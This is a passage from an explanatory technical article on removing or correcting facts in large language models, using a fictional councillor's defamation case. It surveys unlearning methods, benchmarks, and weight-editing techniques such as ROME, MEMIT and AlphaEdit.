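Lizzo and Heck judge that SISA is rarely practical for large language models because it needs a specialised training process and far more storage. It also cannot help with a model that has already been trained without it. If each of the 20 models were as large as the original, every answer would take 20 times the computation.

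In one of the original experiments, Bourtoule and colleagues took an image model already trained on public data and split only the data for its further training into ten shards. This compromise reduced the loss in accuracy to about four points, but SISA cannot remove anything from the shared starting model.

### Language models with removable parts

Several recent language model designs make a similar trade-off. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) uses a mixture of experts, in which each layer has several alternative blocks of weights and a small router selects which of them process each token. One block comes from a model trained on public text. Each owner of a private collection copies that block, freezes the rest of the public model and trains only the copy and its router entry. The owners never share their documents. Deleting an owner's blocks and router entry removes that collection's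 influence completely, without retraining.

Splitting the data like this did not make the model worse overall. The team tested it with seven collections, including news, computer code and Reddit posts, in models of up to 37 billion weights. Across 31 tasks, the combined model scored on average 41 per cent higher than the public model alone. It also beat an ordinary mixture of experts trained on all the data with the same amount of computation. The gains were largest on tasks related to the private collections, so removing a block, such as the Reddit one, means losing whatever it contributed.

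The blocks are very large for a case like Lind's. If the 30 posts were all on Reddit, the company could drop the whole Reddit block or retrain it without them. If they were in the public text, the frozen model that everything else depends on would have been trained on them, and the company would have to retrain the whole model.

*Separable Expert Architecture* (2026) uses smaller units. It freezes the main model, adds shared adapters (small sets of extra weights) for different subject areas, and keeps what it learns from each user in a separate part that the company can delete. This suits a user who wants a chatbot to forget her preferences, but it doesn't remove what the main model learned about her from the web.

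Limited memory language models go furthest, since they keep facts out of the weights from the start. Ordinary training rewards a model for predicting every word, including "fraud" in "convicted of fraud". For a limited memory model, software first marks the words that state facts and copies them into a database. Training then leaves those words out of the error calculation, so the model isn't rewarded for memorising them and learns to look them up instead. *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2025) moved 54.6 million facts into a database, each stored as a subject, a relation and a value. In *Co-LMLM* (2026), Feldman, Zhao and colleagues allow free text instead, and built a database of about 2.2 billion entries from general web pages. Each entry keeps a link to its source document, so a company could find and delete what came from the blogger's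 post.

The reported effect on quality is positive, but the models were tiny. Feldman and colleagues trained models of two sizes. The larger, with 360 million weights, predicted text better than an ordinary model of the same size trained on 40 times as much data, and it roughly matched GPT-4o mini on a test of factual questions. It could consult its database during the test, so the result doesn't compare what the two models store in their weights. The approach requires marking up the entire training set beforehand and adds a step for each lookup. Whether it works in a model hundreds of times larger is an open question.

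Deleting an entry from the database does not always stop the model from producing the fact. In *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, Raeesi and Roed (2026) made 12,228 deletions across thirteen databases, covering the alternative names for each item, and left the model unchanged. The model could still produce 0.7 per cent of the deleted facts with the original database, and 13.6 per cent with the most difficult of the databases they built for the test. A fact could survive in the weights, or the model could reach it through a different or merely similar entry. The wording of the question made no independent difference. Raeesi and Roed conclude that success depends mostly on whoever manages the database. If an accusation had been reposted thirty times, that person could easily miss some of the copies.

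### Drawing up the forget set

All these methods start from a list of documents. In the example so far, Lind's company already had this list, but in practice someone has to compile it. Even a search that allows for misspellings and translations will miss a post that calls her "our finance chair", or a paraphrase that accuses her without using any of the expected words. It will also turn up other people called Marta Lind. Some of the pages it finds will quote the accusation to refute it, and deleting those would also remove the refutation.

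Most of the text about her is also by other people. She can easily list her own posts, but the harmful documents were posted by the blogger, reposters and strangers on forums. A report of a council meeting may contain one sentence about her and forty about her colleagues, and the company has to decide whether to remove the report, the sentence or only her name. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* warns that a forget set assembled for convenience can omit records that contributed to the output, and that a fact may come from records nobody can identify.

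Memorisation rises with the logarithm of the number of copies, so missing a few can have a disproportionate effect. If the company finds and removes 27 of the 30 documents, it eliminates 90 per cent of the copies but undoes only about two thirds of the increase in memorisation that came from repetition. This is a rough calculation from an average relationship, and three obscure posts might have no effect at all. But the company can't assume that removing nearly all the copies will remove nearly all of what the model memorised from them.

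Quicker methods also suffer from incomplete lists. Triantafillou and colleagues describe experiments from 2024 in which methods designed to undo the effect of listed training examples failed badly when the researchers listed only some of the deliberately corrupted ones.

The company could filter more broadly, but the retraining experiment described earlier showed that this can discard a lot of text and still give an incomplete result. The company also has to keep its list of what to remove, or the next collection of web pages will bring the same posts back. Filtering data before the first training run matters most for models with public weights, but developers who do this have the same difficulty deciding what belongs on the list.

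### Whether a quicker method can match retraining

Because retraining is expensive, most researchers try to adjust the existing weights instead. Yu, He and colleagues (2025) asked in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* whether this can reproduce the result of retraining. They studied methods that start from the final weights and learn only from the forget set. The simplest is gradient ascent, which reverses the usual training step by moving each weight in the direction that increases the error on the forget set.

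They consider two models trained on the same datasets in a different order. The models have different weights, but the standard requires both to match a model trained without the forget set. The unlearning method has no information about the order, so it applies the same procedure to both. If the resulting models differ greatly, at least one of them has failed to meet the standard.

Yu and colleagues prove that this happens in a simplified case, linear regression with more weights than training examples. After enough steps of gradient ascent, the average squared difference between the two models' predictions satisfies

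difference after t steps ≥ c × (1 + ρ)^(2t)

where c and ρ are positive numbers that depend on the data, the step size and how far apart the models started. Each step moves a model in proportion to its current error, so the model with the larger error moves further and the gap compounds like interest. With ρ = 0.05, the bound grows about 130-fold over 50 steps.

The experiments matter more to practitioners than the proof because they show models trained in different orders diverging within a few steps of gradient ascent. Gradient ascent has no natural stopping point and will ruin any model if run long enough, whatever the training order, so engineers stop early.

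The team fine-tuned five language models of 1 to 14 billion weights on four datasets: general instructions, facts about fictional authors, mathematics, and refusals of unsafe requests. They made four versions of each model, training on the refusals first, second, third or last, and then unlearned the refusals from all four in the same way. In some models, the effect on mathematical accuracy differed by more than 20 percentage points between versions. Unlearning was usually slowest when the refusals came last. In Llama 3.1 8B, gradient ascent lowered the average log-probability of a refusal by 14.9 when the refusals came first and by only 2.9 when they came last.

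In a smaller experiment that bears more directly on defamation, researchers taught a model two wordings of the same unwanted answer, using six different training orders, and then made it unlearn one of them. In four of the six cases, the other wording survived. By analogy, a company might remove "convicted fraudster" but leave "served time for fraud" in place. Whether that happens could depend on the training order, which an outside engineer may not know.

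The paper's title is somewhat broader than its results. The proof covers gradient ascent in linear models, and the experiments cover two further methods of the same family. In every experiment, the material removed had been learned in fine-tuning, so removing material learned in pre-training remains untested. Yu and colleagues also exclude methods that use some of the retained data, and methods like SISA that prepare for removal during training. They conclude that no method can learn only from the forget set, work without information about the training order, and still reliably match a retrained model.

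Retained data can make a large difference, at least in simple models. In *Efficient machine unlearning with minimax optimality*, Xie, Zhang and Li (2026) correct a trained model using the forget set and a small random sample of the remaining data. For models fitted by least squares, they prove that their correction is as accurate as any method with the same information can be, up to a constant factor, and in their tests it came close to full retraining. But their theory assumes far fewer weights than documents in the forget set, while Lind's case has 30 documents and billions of weights.

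### Fabrication after retraining

Retraining does not help in the version of Lind's case where no training document contains the accusation, because a new model trained on the same data would have the same tendency to invent one. Since training involves randomness, the new model might produce a false accusation about one of her colleagues instead.

Deletion could even make fabrication more likely, because it leaves the model with less information about Lind while her name stays familiar. If the company deletes everything that mentions her next to the word "fraud", it also deletes any article explaining that the fraud took place three years before she took over the committee. This is an inference from how fabrication seems to arise, and no experiment appears to have measured the effect. If the inference is right, adding accurate text about Lind before retraining could help her more than removing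 text.

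## Training a finished model to forget

Training a finished model a little further takes far less computation than retraining it from scratch. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) ran all the removals in *TOFU* on two graphics processors. Researchers call this method approximate unlearning because the adjusted model should behave like one retrained without the forget set, but nobody has proved that it does.

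Most of these methods minimise the same kind of sum, which *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* gives in roughly this form:

total = removal term on the forget set + error on the retain set + distance from the original weights

The engineer multiplies each part by a factor she chooses, which may be zero for some parts. In Marta Lind's case, the forget set would be the 30 documents. The retain set might contain the council's own pages about her, articles on her colleagues and a sample of unrelated text. The methods differ mainly in the removal term.

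### Gradient ascent and its collapse

Gradient ascent, the method used in the experiments on training order, changes the minus sign in the ordinary training step to a plus. The error on an answer is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives that answer. Ordinary training settles down because the slopes shrink as p moves towards 1 and the error towards zero. Gradient ascent does not settle, because −log p grows without limit as p falls towards zero.

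Gradient ascent pushes hardest on the examples it has already removed. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a simple classifier. The push on the correct answer's score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that answer. When p is 99 per cent, the push has a strength of 0.01. Once p has dropped to 1 per cent, the strength is 0.99 and stays near that level. In a language model, this also damages grammar and unrelated facts, because the same weights handle them.

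Zhang and colleagues call the result catastrophic collapse. On their smallest task, the model came closest to a retrained one at the sixth step, then rapidly got worse. An engineer can stop early, but Zhang and colleagues found no pattern in when to stop. Maini and colleagues saw answers turn into gibberish after only two passes through the forget set. One model, asked about an invented author's career, ended up repeating the word "running".

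An obvious remedy is to add the retain set, which gives a method called gradient difference:

loss = error on the retain set − error on the forget set

One modification of gradient ascent also trains the model on an example it should keep, drawn from a "retain set", for every example it has to forget. A variant penalises any difference between the new model's predictions on the retain set and the original model's. Maini and colleagues found that retained data helped. But the loss term for forgetting has no lower limit, and in Zhang and colleagues' tests gradient ascent collapsed even with a retain term.

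### Negative preference optimisation

Zhang and colleagues' own method, negative preference optimisation (NPO), changes the removal term so that it runs out of force. They adapted it from a fine-tuning technique that shows a model pairs of answers, one better and one worse. NPO keeps only the worse answer, which here is the text to forget:

loss = (2 ÷ b) × average of log(1 + r^b)

Here r is the example's probability now divided by its probability at the start, and b is a setting that the engineer chooses. As r falls towards zero, the loss also falls to zero and can go no lower. The slope for each example is the gradient ascent slope multiplied by a weight:

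weight on the example = 2r^b ÷ (1 + r^b)

At the start r is 1, so the weight is 1 and NPO takes the same step as gradient ascent. With b = 0.1, a common setting, the weight is 0.77 when the probability has dropped to a hundredth of its original value (r = 0.01), about 0.18 at r = 10^-10, and 0.02 at r = 10^-20. These values of r are less extreme than they look, because r refers to the whole answer, whose probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. In an answer of 20 tokens, r reaches 10^-10 when each token's probability falls to about a third of its original value.

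NPO slows the collapse, but the model can still collapse. For a simple logistic model, Zhang and colleagues prove that gradient ascent moves the model away from its starting point in proportion to the number of steps, while NPO moves it in proportion to the logarithm of that number. Going from 100 steps to 1,000 moves the model about ten times as far under gradient ascent, but only adds a fixed distance under NPO. If b is close to zero, NPO behaves almost like gradient ascent. However, *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) found that gradient ascent removed the targeted data more strongly than NPO did.

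Engineers usually combine NPO with a retain term. Zhang and colleagues expected the retain term to protect the rest of the model and were surprised that it also improved forgetting, up to a point. They suspect that the retained examples preserve the form of an answer while NPO removes the facts in it. The combined method did produce fluent sentences with the wrong names and details. Such errors are fine for an invented author, but in Lind's case they could be new false statements about her.

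### Refusals, scrambled topics and single words

A refusal avoids that risk. Maini and colleagues paired each question in the forget set with one of 100 versions of "I don't know" and trained on the pairs in the ordinary way:

loss = error on the retain set + error on the "I don't know" answers

Neither term can fall below zero, so neither pushes the model to collapse. However, Zhang and colleagues report that models trained this way also answered "I don't know" to common-sense questions.

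Sometimes a whole topic has to go, as when a developer wants a model to have no detailed knowledge of how to make weapons. The developer doesn't mind losing some harmless material around it. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced a method for this case, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU). It works on activations, the numbers that each layer of a model computes from a text and passes on to the next:

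loss = distance of the activations on forget texts from a random vector + a × distance of the activations on retain texts from their original values

The training changes only a few layers. When the topic comes up, those layers pass on something close to noise, and the later layers can't do much with it. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) says RMU can lower scores on a test of hazardous biology without greatly lowering scores on general knowledge. It also notes that the changed weights don't show what the model has lost. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) objects that RMU disturbs activations indiscriminately, although dangerous and harmless knowledge overlap in them. The method suits Lind badly for the same reason, since scrambling everything connected with her name would also erase her voting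 record.

More recent work instead narrows the target to single words. In "Marta Lind is a convicted fraudster", the accusation is in the last two words, but gradient ascent and NPO also lower the probability of "is a". Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Unlearning What Matters*, hide the nouns in a question and measure how much the probability of each token in the answer changes. They combine this change with the model's uncertainty about each token to produce a score, and concentrate the removal on the highest-scoring tokens. When applied to gradient ascent, NPO and RMU in three models, this method led to better forgetting and less damage than treating all tokens in a sequence alike.

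### What the test beds measure

Checking any of these methods on a real chatbot is difficult because there is no retrained model to compare it with. TOFU avoids this problem by using fictional authors. Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 write 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors, then fine-tuned models on them. The task is to forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. Because they appear nowhere else, a second copy of the model fine-tuned only on the remaining authors can serve as the comparison.

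For each question about a forgotten author, TOFU's truth ratio divides the average probability of several wrong answers by the probability of a reworded right answer. A statistical test then compares the ratios from the unlearned model with those from the reference model. The test's p-value is the forget quality, and if it is above 0.05, the test can't reliably distinguish the two models. A second score, model utility, is the harmonic mean of nine measurements on the remaining invented authors, on real authors and on world facts, so one very bad result pulls down the whole score.

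In the original 2024 tests, no method reached a forget quality of 0.05 on the two-author task, and on larger tasks the models that forgot well became unusable. Within months, NPO with a retain term passed that threshold for 20 authors. With other settings, it later did so for 90 per cent of the authors. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) reached 0.99 on the two-author task by training an assistant model to remember the forget set and subtracting its predictions from the main model's. But that task has only 40 questions, and a statistical test on so few can easily miss a real difference.

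*Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) reports higher forget quality than competing methods on the 2-author and 10-author tasks. Its method, null-space projection, aims to change the model only in directions that don't affect the retained material. The most useful recent figures come from Cheng and colleagues, who ran several methods under the same conditions on the 20-author task. SimNPO is a simplified NPO that needs no comparison with the original model, and UNDIAL trains a model to imitate its own predictions, adjusted to make the memorised words less likely.

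| Method | Forgetting | Other invented authors | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 22.0 | 79.3 | 81.2 |
| Gradient difference | 43.4 | 78.3 | 77.4 |
| NPO | 54.0 | 76.2 | 79.9 |
| SimNPO | 65.5 | 56.0 | 80.3 |
| UNDIAL | 68.3 | 56.3 | 64.2 |

Higher is better in every column. The two methods that forgot most also lost more than 20 points on the authors they were meant to keep. NPO lost only about three, but it retained much more of the target material. The forgetting score rises as an answer overlaps less with the original one. Even a model that has never encountered an author will get some words right, so the ideal score is below 100.

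TOFU is also an easy case in one respect, because the model learns the facts in brief fine-tuning just before it has to forget them. Lind's 30 documents, by contrast, were part of pre-training. Even the latest TOFU experiments, in *Forget What Comes Next* (2026), used a model with only about a billion weights, far fewer than a commercial chatbot has.

*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tests forgetting on BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books, using six criteria. The person asking for removal wants the model not to recite the text, answer questions about it, or reveal that it was in the training data. The company wants the rest of the model to keep working, including after large removals and repeated ones.

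Their 2024 baselines are mostly of historical interest, but they show why a score of zero can be a bad sign. A model retrained without the news articles still scored 33.1 on questions about them, since some answers can be guessed. Gradient ascent and NPO without retained data both scored 0 on these questions, but also on the articles they should have kept. Even when a model otherwise works well, an outsider can infer that someone removed a text if the model assigns it a much lower probability than text it has never seen. Someone testing the model on the blogger's post could learn this way that there had been an accusation.

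*RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) uses 200 real, very famous people as the targets to forget. The engineer gets the model and a name, such as Stephen King, but no documents to forget or retain. Jin and colleagues had the model write texts about the person and used these as the forget set. On Llama 3 8B, gradient ascent on these texts caused about as much forgetting as gradient ascent on Wikipedia pages, with less damage to related knowledge. On a smaller model, the model's own texts caused much more forgetting than Wikipedia pages did.

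If no training document accuses Lind, the company could sample the chatbot's false statements about her and run NPO on those. That should make the chatbot less likely to repeat them, but this is a guess, because RWKU and the other test beds target facts that the models learned in training, not fabrications.

In the original RWKU tests, Llama 3 8B scored 79.6 on questions and exercises about a target person before unlearning, 41.9 after gradient ascent and 26.2 after NPO. Training it to say "I don't know" lowered its score on direct questions from 76.4 to 13.4, but its score on filling in blanks in sentences about the person fell only from 85.9 to 72.7. The model had learned to decline questions but kept most of the facts. More recent work often uses a harder set-up. *Learning What to Forget* (2026), for example, removes knowledge of ten public figures in a single run.

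TOFU and RWKU both test whether a model can forget a person entirely, whereas Lind wants one statement removed and the rest kept. Maini and colleagues mention this narrower task but leave it for later work. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) describes newer benchmarks that target individual facts, and check reworded questions and facts that the model can reach in several steps. The section on testing covers how far any of these benchmarks can be trusted.

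### Damage to neighbouring people and topics

Unlearning does the most damage to knowledge closely related to what is being removed. When Maini and colleagues used gradient difference to make Llama 2 7B forget ten invented authors, its accuracy fell sharply on the other invented authors, less on real authors, and hardly at all on general facts. A company that ran only a standard test of general knowledge afterwards would have missed most of the damage.

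Jin and colleagues test for this with questions just outside the target. A model that has forgotten Stephen King should no longer be able to name the author of *The Shining*, but it should still be able to name the actor who plays Jack Torrance in the film. Llama 3 8B's score on such questions fell from 90.7 to 79.0 after gradient ascent and to 72.6 after NPO, which removed more of the target knowledge but also did more damage. Training the model to prefer made-up descriptions of the person had a wider effect, lowering its score on a test of unrelated facts from 53.5 to 25.8, presumably because it had learned to make things up in general.

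The subjects closest to Lind are the other councillors, the finance committee and the real fraud case of 2016. An engineer who suppresses "Lind" together with "fraud" could make the model vaguer about the conviction of Lind's predecessor, which is a matter of public record. The engineer can guard against this by putting pages on those subjects in the retain set, provided she thinks of them. Maini and colleagues expect text close in meaning to the forget set to make the best retain set, but to be hard to find. For the famous people in RWKU, *Learning What to Forget* uses ten other public figures as a substitute.

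It may also help to change less of the model. Jin and colleagues trained four consecutive layers at a time and left the rest unchanged. Changing the early layers gave better forgetting without affecting the neighbouring knowledge. They suggest that early layers may store more facts or that the training may distort the meaning of the person's name, but don't decide between the two.

### Why some examples resist removal

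Some examples are much harder to remove than others, a difference that average results don't show. Cheng and colleagues looked for the cause in circuits, the sets of connections inside a model that produce a given answer. They ran an unlearning method repeatedly to find examples that it reliably removed and others that reliably survived, then traced the circuits of both groups in the original model. The easily removed examples used short routes through the early and middle layers, while the hard ones used longer routes that ran closer to the output.

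This gives a score that an engineer can calculate for any example before trying to remove it:

difficulty = (1 − similarity to the easy circuit) ÷ [(1 − similarity to the easy circuit) + (1 − similarity to the hard circuit)]

If an example's circuit has a similarity of 0.4 to the easy one and 0.8 to the hard one, its difficulty is 0.6 ÷ 0.8, or 0.75. Cheng and colleagues used this score to build easy and hard versions of the 20-author task. Averaged over the four methods in the table, the forgetting score was 14.1 points lower on the hard set than on the standard one, and 3.3 points higher on the easy set. NPO's score fell most on the hard set, from 54.0 to 35.7. Forgetting the hard set also did more damage elsewhere in the model.

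The score was expected to work for gradient difference, because Cheng and colleagues used that method to pick the reference examples, but it also worked for the other methods, which is more interesting. It is unclear whether the long circuits make an example hard to remove or are merely correlated with something else that does. Cheng and colleagues cite earlier studies which found that examples are harder to remove when they are strongly memorised or resemble the retain set. An accusation against a woman could meet both conditions if thirty sites repeat it and many harmless pages also mention her.

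So a company can't promise Lind much based on a benchmark average, because the same method with the same settings might fix one complainant's problem and leave hers nearly unchanged.

### Working from the forget set alone

Plain gradient ascent and NPO use only the finished model and the forget set. Yu and colleagues showed that such methods can go wrong because they lack information about the training order. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) proves that they can also fail because they lack information about the remaining data.

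Suppose a program learns a pass mark from exam results by recording the lowest score that passed. In one school the passing scores are 50, 55 and 70, and in another they are 50, 65 and 70, so both programs learn a pass mark of 50. In each school, the student who scored 50 then asks for that result to be removed. Retraining without that score would give a pass mark of 55 in the first school and 65 in the second. A method that is given only the trained program and the result to delete receives the same input in both schools, so it has to give the same output, which is wrong in at least one of them.

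Training discarded the second-lowest score because it made no difference at the time. A program that could handle the deletion would have had to store that score. Radić and colleagues prove that, for learners of this kind, the information the model must store grows at least in proportion to the number of examples it might have to forget. For one standard type of linear classifier, they show that no useful method of this kind can guarantee a close match with retraining for every dataset and every deletion request.

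These results concern the worst case in simple models. A large language model memorises far more than a pass mark, and the proof does not rule out a good result for Lind's 30 documents. But the general trade-off is awkward for privacy, because to forget one person properly, a company must either have a model that memorises more about its training data or keep the remaining data and use them during removal.

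### When requests keep arriving

A chatbot company would receive complaints repeatedly. Lee and colleagues applied unlearning four times in a row, with a different batch of news articles each time, and the models tended to get much worse as the requests added up. Handling many requests together doesn't avoid the problem. Lee and colleagues found that models also became less useful as a single forget set grew, and in Jin and colleagues' tests, gradient ascent began to ruin the model when it had to remove 30 people at once. Training the model to refuse held up better with many targets.

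Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *FIT to Forget*, studied much longer sequences of requests. When they applied gradient ascent to Llama 3 8B one request at a time, accuracy collapsed after about 25 requests, on both the retained and the forgotten material. They attribute this to repetition between requests, instability from one step to the next, and gradual drift of the weights. Repetition does harm because similar requests all lower the probability of the same ordinary words. Forgetting thirty reposts of an accusation against Lind would lower the probability of "council" and "committee" thirty times, along with that of "fraudster".

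The FIT method treats each cause separately. It splits every request into short passages and compares them with everything the model has already had to forget. If a passage is very similar to an earlier one, FIT skips it unless leaving it out would noticeably change the model's error on the request. FIT checks the error because a similarity measure would rate "My name is Alice" and "My name is Bob" as almost the same, even though they concern different people.

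Next, FIT estimates how strongly the model relies on the material by measuring how sensitive the model's error is to small changes in the input. If the reliance is low, FIT uses an aggressive method that trains the model on random labels. If it is moderate, FIT uses NPO, and if it is high, FIT adds a penalty to NPO for changing the predictions on retained data. Finally, FIT switches off each layer in turn to find those that matter most for the request, and changes only a chosen percentage of them. Xu and colleagues warn against choosing too few layers, because the information can then survive in the rest of the model and come back.

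Researchers tested FIT, a method for handling repeated requests to forget, on five models of up to 14 billion weights. They made up to 300 requests in a row, while earlier studies had typically stopped before ten. The models still did well on general tests of knowledge and mathematics afterwards. On Llama 3 8B, FIT scored up to 0.09 higher on forgetting and up to 0.08 higher on retention than two earlier methods for repeated requests, on scales from 0 to 1. GPT-4o wrote the texts to be forgotten, which covered personal information, copyrighted works and harmful content.

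Handling three hundred requests is a great advance on handling ten, but a popular chatbot could receive that many in a short time. Xu and colleagues point out that an attacker could flood a company with deletion requests to wreck its model, so whoever handles Lind's complaint would have to verify it before changing any weights.

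## Correcting one fact by editing the weights

The methods in the last section make a statement less likely but don't control what the model outputs instead. Marta Lind wants the chatbot to answer that she has no criminal record, and European data protection law gives people a right to have inaccurate data corrected. Model editing is meant to make such corrections by changing a small part of the weights.

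A correction can fail in more ways than a deletion. The model has to give the new answer however the question is worded, and it has to drop details that depended on the old answer, such as the prison where Lind supposedly served her sentence. Its answers about other people have to stay the same, including those about her predecessor, who did go to prison. The model also has to keep producing readable text, since some edits leave a model repeating a single word.

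### Finding where the model recalls a fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced the best-known editing method, rank-one model editing (ROME). They first looked for the place where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, recalls a fact. Each layer of such a model has two main parts: attention, which passes information between the tokens of a text, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. The search took three steps:

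1. They gave the model the words "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it completed with "Seattle", and recorded all its activations.
2. They ran the same words again but added random noise to the tokens of "Space Needle", which made "Seattle" much less likely.
3. They repeated the noisy run many times, each time restoring one of the recorded activations, and measured how much of the probability of "Seattle" came back.

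Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one activation in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. At that token, the feed-forward networks mattered much more than attention. Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward networks in the middle layers retrieve what the model has learned about a subject as the model finishes processing the subject's name. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) repeated the tracing on Google's Gemma 2 2B and chose layers 3 to 10 for its edits.

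However, an edit to one layer might leave the old answer reachable through the alternative routes that Hochman and colleagues found.

### Computing the smallest change

ROME treats one of these feed-forward networks as a table of keys and values. The key, k, is a list of numbers that represents the subject. Multiplying the key by a matrix of weights, W, gives the value, Wk. The value is another list of numbers, which encodes the information retrieved about that subject.

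To edit a fact about Lind, an engineer first computes her key, k*, by averaging the activations at the end of her name over a set of short texts. She then searches for a new value, v*, that would make the model give the right answer if the network produced it. This search leaves the weights alone. Only then does she change the matrix:

new W = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ

Λ = (v* − Wk*) ÷ ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

Here Wk* is the value the model currently retrieves for Lind, so v* − Wk* is the correction it needs. C summarises the keys already in use, which Meng and colleagues estimated from Wikipedia text, and C⁻¹ is its inverse. The raised T turns a column of numbers into a row. Multiplying the new W by k* gives exactly v*, because the denominator cancels. For any other key k, the value moves by this fraction of the same correction:

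(C⁻¹k*)ᵀk ÷ ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

If the fraction is 0.05 for one of Lind's colleagues, the colleague's value moves by 5% of the correction. This edit changes the existing keys' values less, measured by squared error, than any other edit that gives Lind's key its new value.

When ROME searches for v*, it penalises any change in how the model continues the words "[name] is a", so that an edit to Pierre Curie's profession doesn't also change what kind of thing the model describes him as. In a defamation case, this penalty could protect the accusation that the engineer wants to replace, for example if the model continues "Marta Lind is a" with "convicted fraudster". The engineer would then have to remove or rewrite the penalty.

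Meng and colleagues tested ROME by inserting false facts, such as that Pierre Curie worked in medicine, because a model is unlikely to assign them a high probability before the edit. In GPT-2 XL, the new answer became more probable than the old one in almost every case, and in 96.4 per cent of reworded prompts. In prompts about similar subjects, which the edit should not have affected, the right answer was the more probable one 75.4 per cent of the time, down from 78.1 per cent before editing. After the Curie edit, the model also described him as the inventor of the first vaccine, which is consistent with the inserted fact but was not part of the edit.

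### Many edits at once

ROME changes one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended it to thousands with a method called MEMIT. The change to one layer's matrix is

change in W = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

where K₁ contains the keys of all the subjects to edit, R contains the corrections they need, and C₀ represents the existing keys. Increasing C₀ protects existing facts more strongly but makes the new ones less exact.

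MEMIT spreads the correction over several layers. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, it edits layers 3 to 8. Layer 3 supplies a sixth of the correction, layer 4 supplies a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest. Each layer therefore contributes about the same amount, and none has to change much.

After 10,000 false facts were inserted together, the new answer was more probable than the old one in 98.9 per cent of cases and in 88.6 per cent of reworded prompts. The score for similar subjects fell from 83.5 to 73.7 per cent. When the team applied ROME 10,000 times in succession, the edited model scored about 50 per cent on all three measures, the same as guessing between the old and new answers.

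Both methods change a fact in only one direction. An edit to "Tim Cook is CEO of Apple" does not change "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook". A company that corrected the answer to "Who is Marta Lind?" would need a separate edit for "Which councillor has a fraud conviction?"

### Protecting other facts

Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, tried to reduce the side effects by restricting edits to directions that existing facts don't use. They collected the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia into a matrix K₀. From these they computed a projection matrix, P, which strips out the part of any proposed change Δ that would alter the values of those keys:

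(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀

The edit itself resembles MEMIT's:

change in W = RK₁ᵀP(KₚKₚᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹

Kₚ contains the keys from earlier edits, which the method is also designed to preserve, and the identity matrix I keeps the change small.

After 2,000 successive edits to Llama 3 8B, the new answer was more probable than the old one in 98.9 per cent of cases with AlphaEdit and 65.7 per cent with MEMIT. On GPT-J, the figure for MEMIT was 98.6 per cent, so AlphaEdit's advantage depends on the model.

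In the same Llama test, the score for similar subjects still fell from 89.5 to 67.9 per cent with AlphaEdit. Its guarantee covers only the keys in the sample, and a random sample from Wikipedia is unlikely to include Lind's fellow councillors. The guarantee is also approximate, because hardly any direction is completely unused and Fang and colleagues treat nearly unused ones as unused.

### Negation, rewording and consequences

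The correction Lind wants is a negative statement, which is awkward for editing. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) shows that an edited model tends to produce the same target word whether the edit says "is" or "is not", and whether the question contains "is" or "is not". An edit based on "Marta Lind is not a fraudster" could therefore strengthen the link between her name and "fraudster". The paper suggests that edits often rely on shortcuts that push the model towards certain words without changing what it represents about the subject. An engineer would do better to use a sentence that doesn't mention the accusation, such as "Marta Lind is a councillor in good standing".

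The rewording tests described here use English, so they don't show whether an edit made with English sentences would also change the answer to a question in German. A company should test each language separately, because Elhelo and colleagues found that even a new question format can make the model use different components.

An edit should also change whatever follows from the corrected fact. If Lind has no conviction, she received no sentence and served no time in prison. Cohen, Biran and colleagues built a benchmark of several thousand edits, with questions about their consequences, in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023). If an edit changes who someone's mother is, for example, the model should also name the right siblings. They counted only edits that had succeeded on the fact itself, and only questions whose underlying facts the model knew before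 the edit.

Even so, average accuracy was only 38 to 66 per cent, depending on the model. Edits nearly always carried over to another name for the same subject. They carried over to logical consequences much less often, especially for popular subjects. With ROME on GPT-J, accuracy on logical consequences was 53.8 per cent for randomly chosen subjects and 5.5 per cent for popular ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest that popular subjects have more connected facts that need to change. That might make Lind an easier case, but there is less evidence on people like her. *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024), for instance, mainly used popular subjects because models are more likely to recognise them.

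When ROME failed on these questions, the model gave its old answer in 20 to 27 per cent of the cases that Cohen and colleagues examined. In the others, it declined to answer, gave a new wrong answer or produced unrelated text. After the edit, a question about Lind's prison sentence could therefore produce a different invented term. Putting the new fact in the prompt, without changing any weights, worked better than ROME, by 29 percentage points on a Llama model with 7 billion weights.

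### Results under realistic testing

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, tested whether editing can correct mistakes that models actually make. They assembled 19,249 questions from existing question sets and selected those that Llama 2 7B answered wrongly. They then edited the model separately for each question. Across six editing methods, it answered an average of 38.5 per cent correctly after editing, compared with about 96 per cent reported in earlier work. ROME reached 58.5 per cent and MEMIT 55.2 per cent, while a comparatively simple fine-tuning method reached 61.1 per cent.

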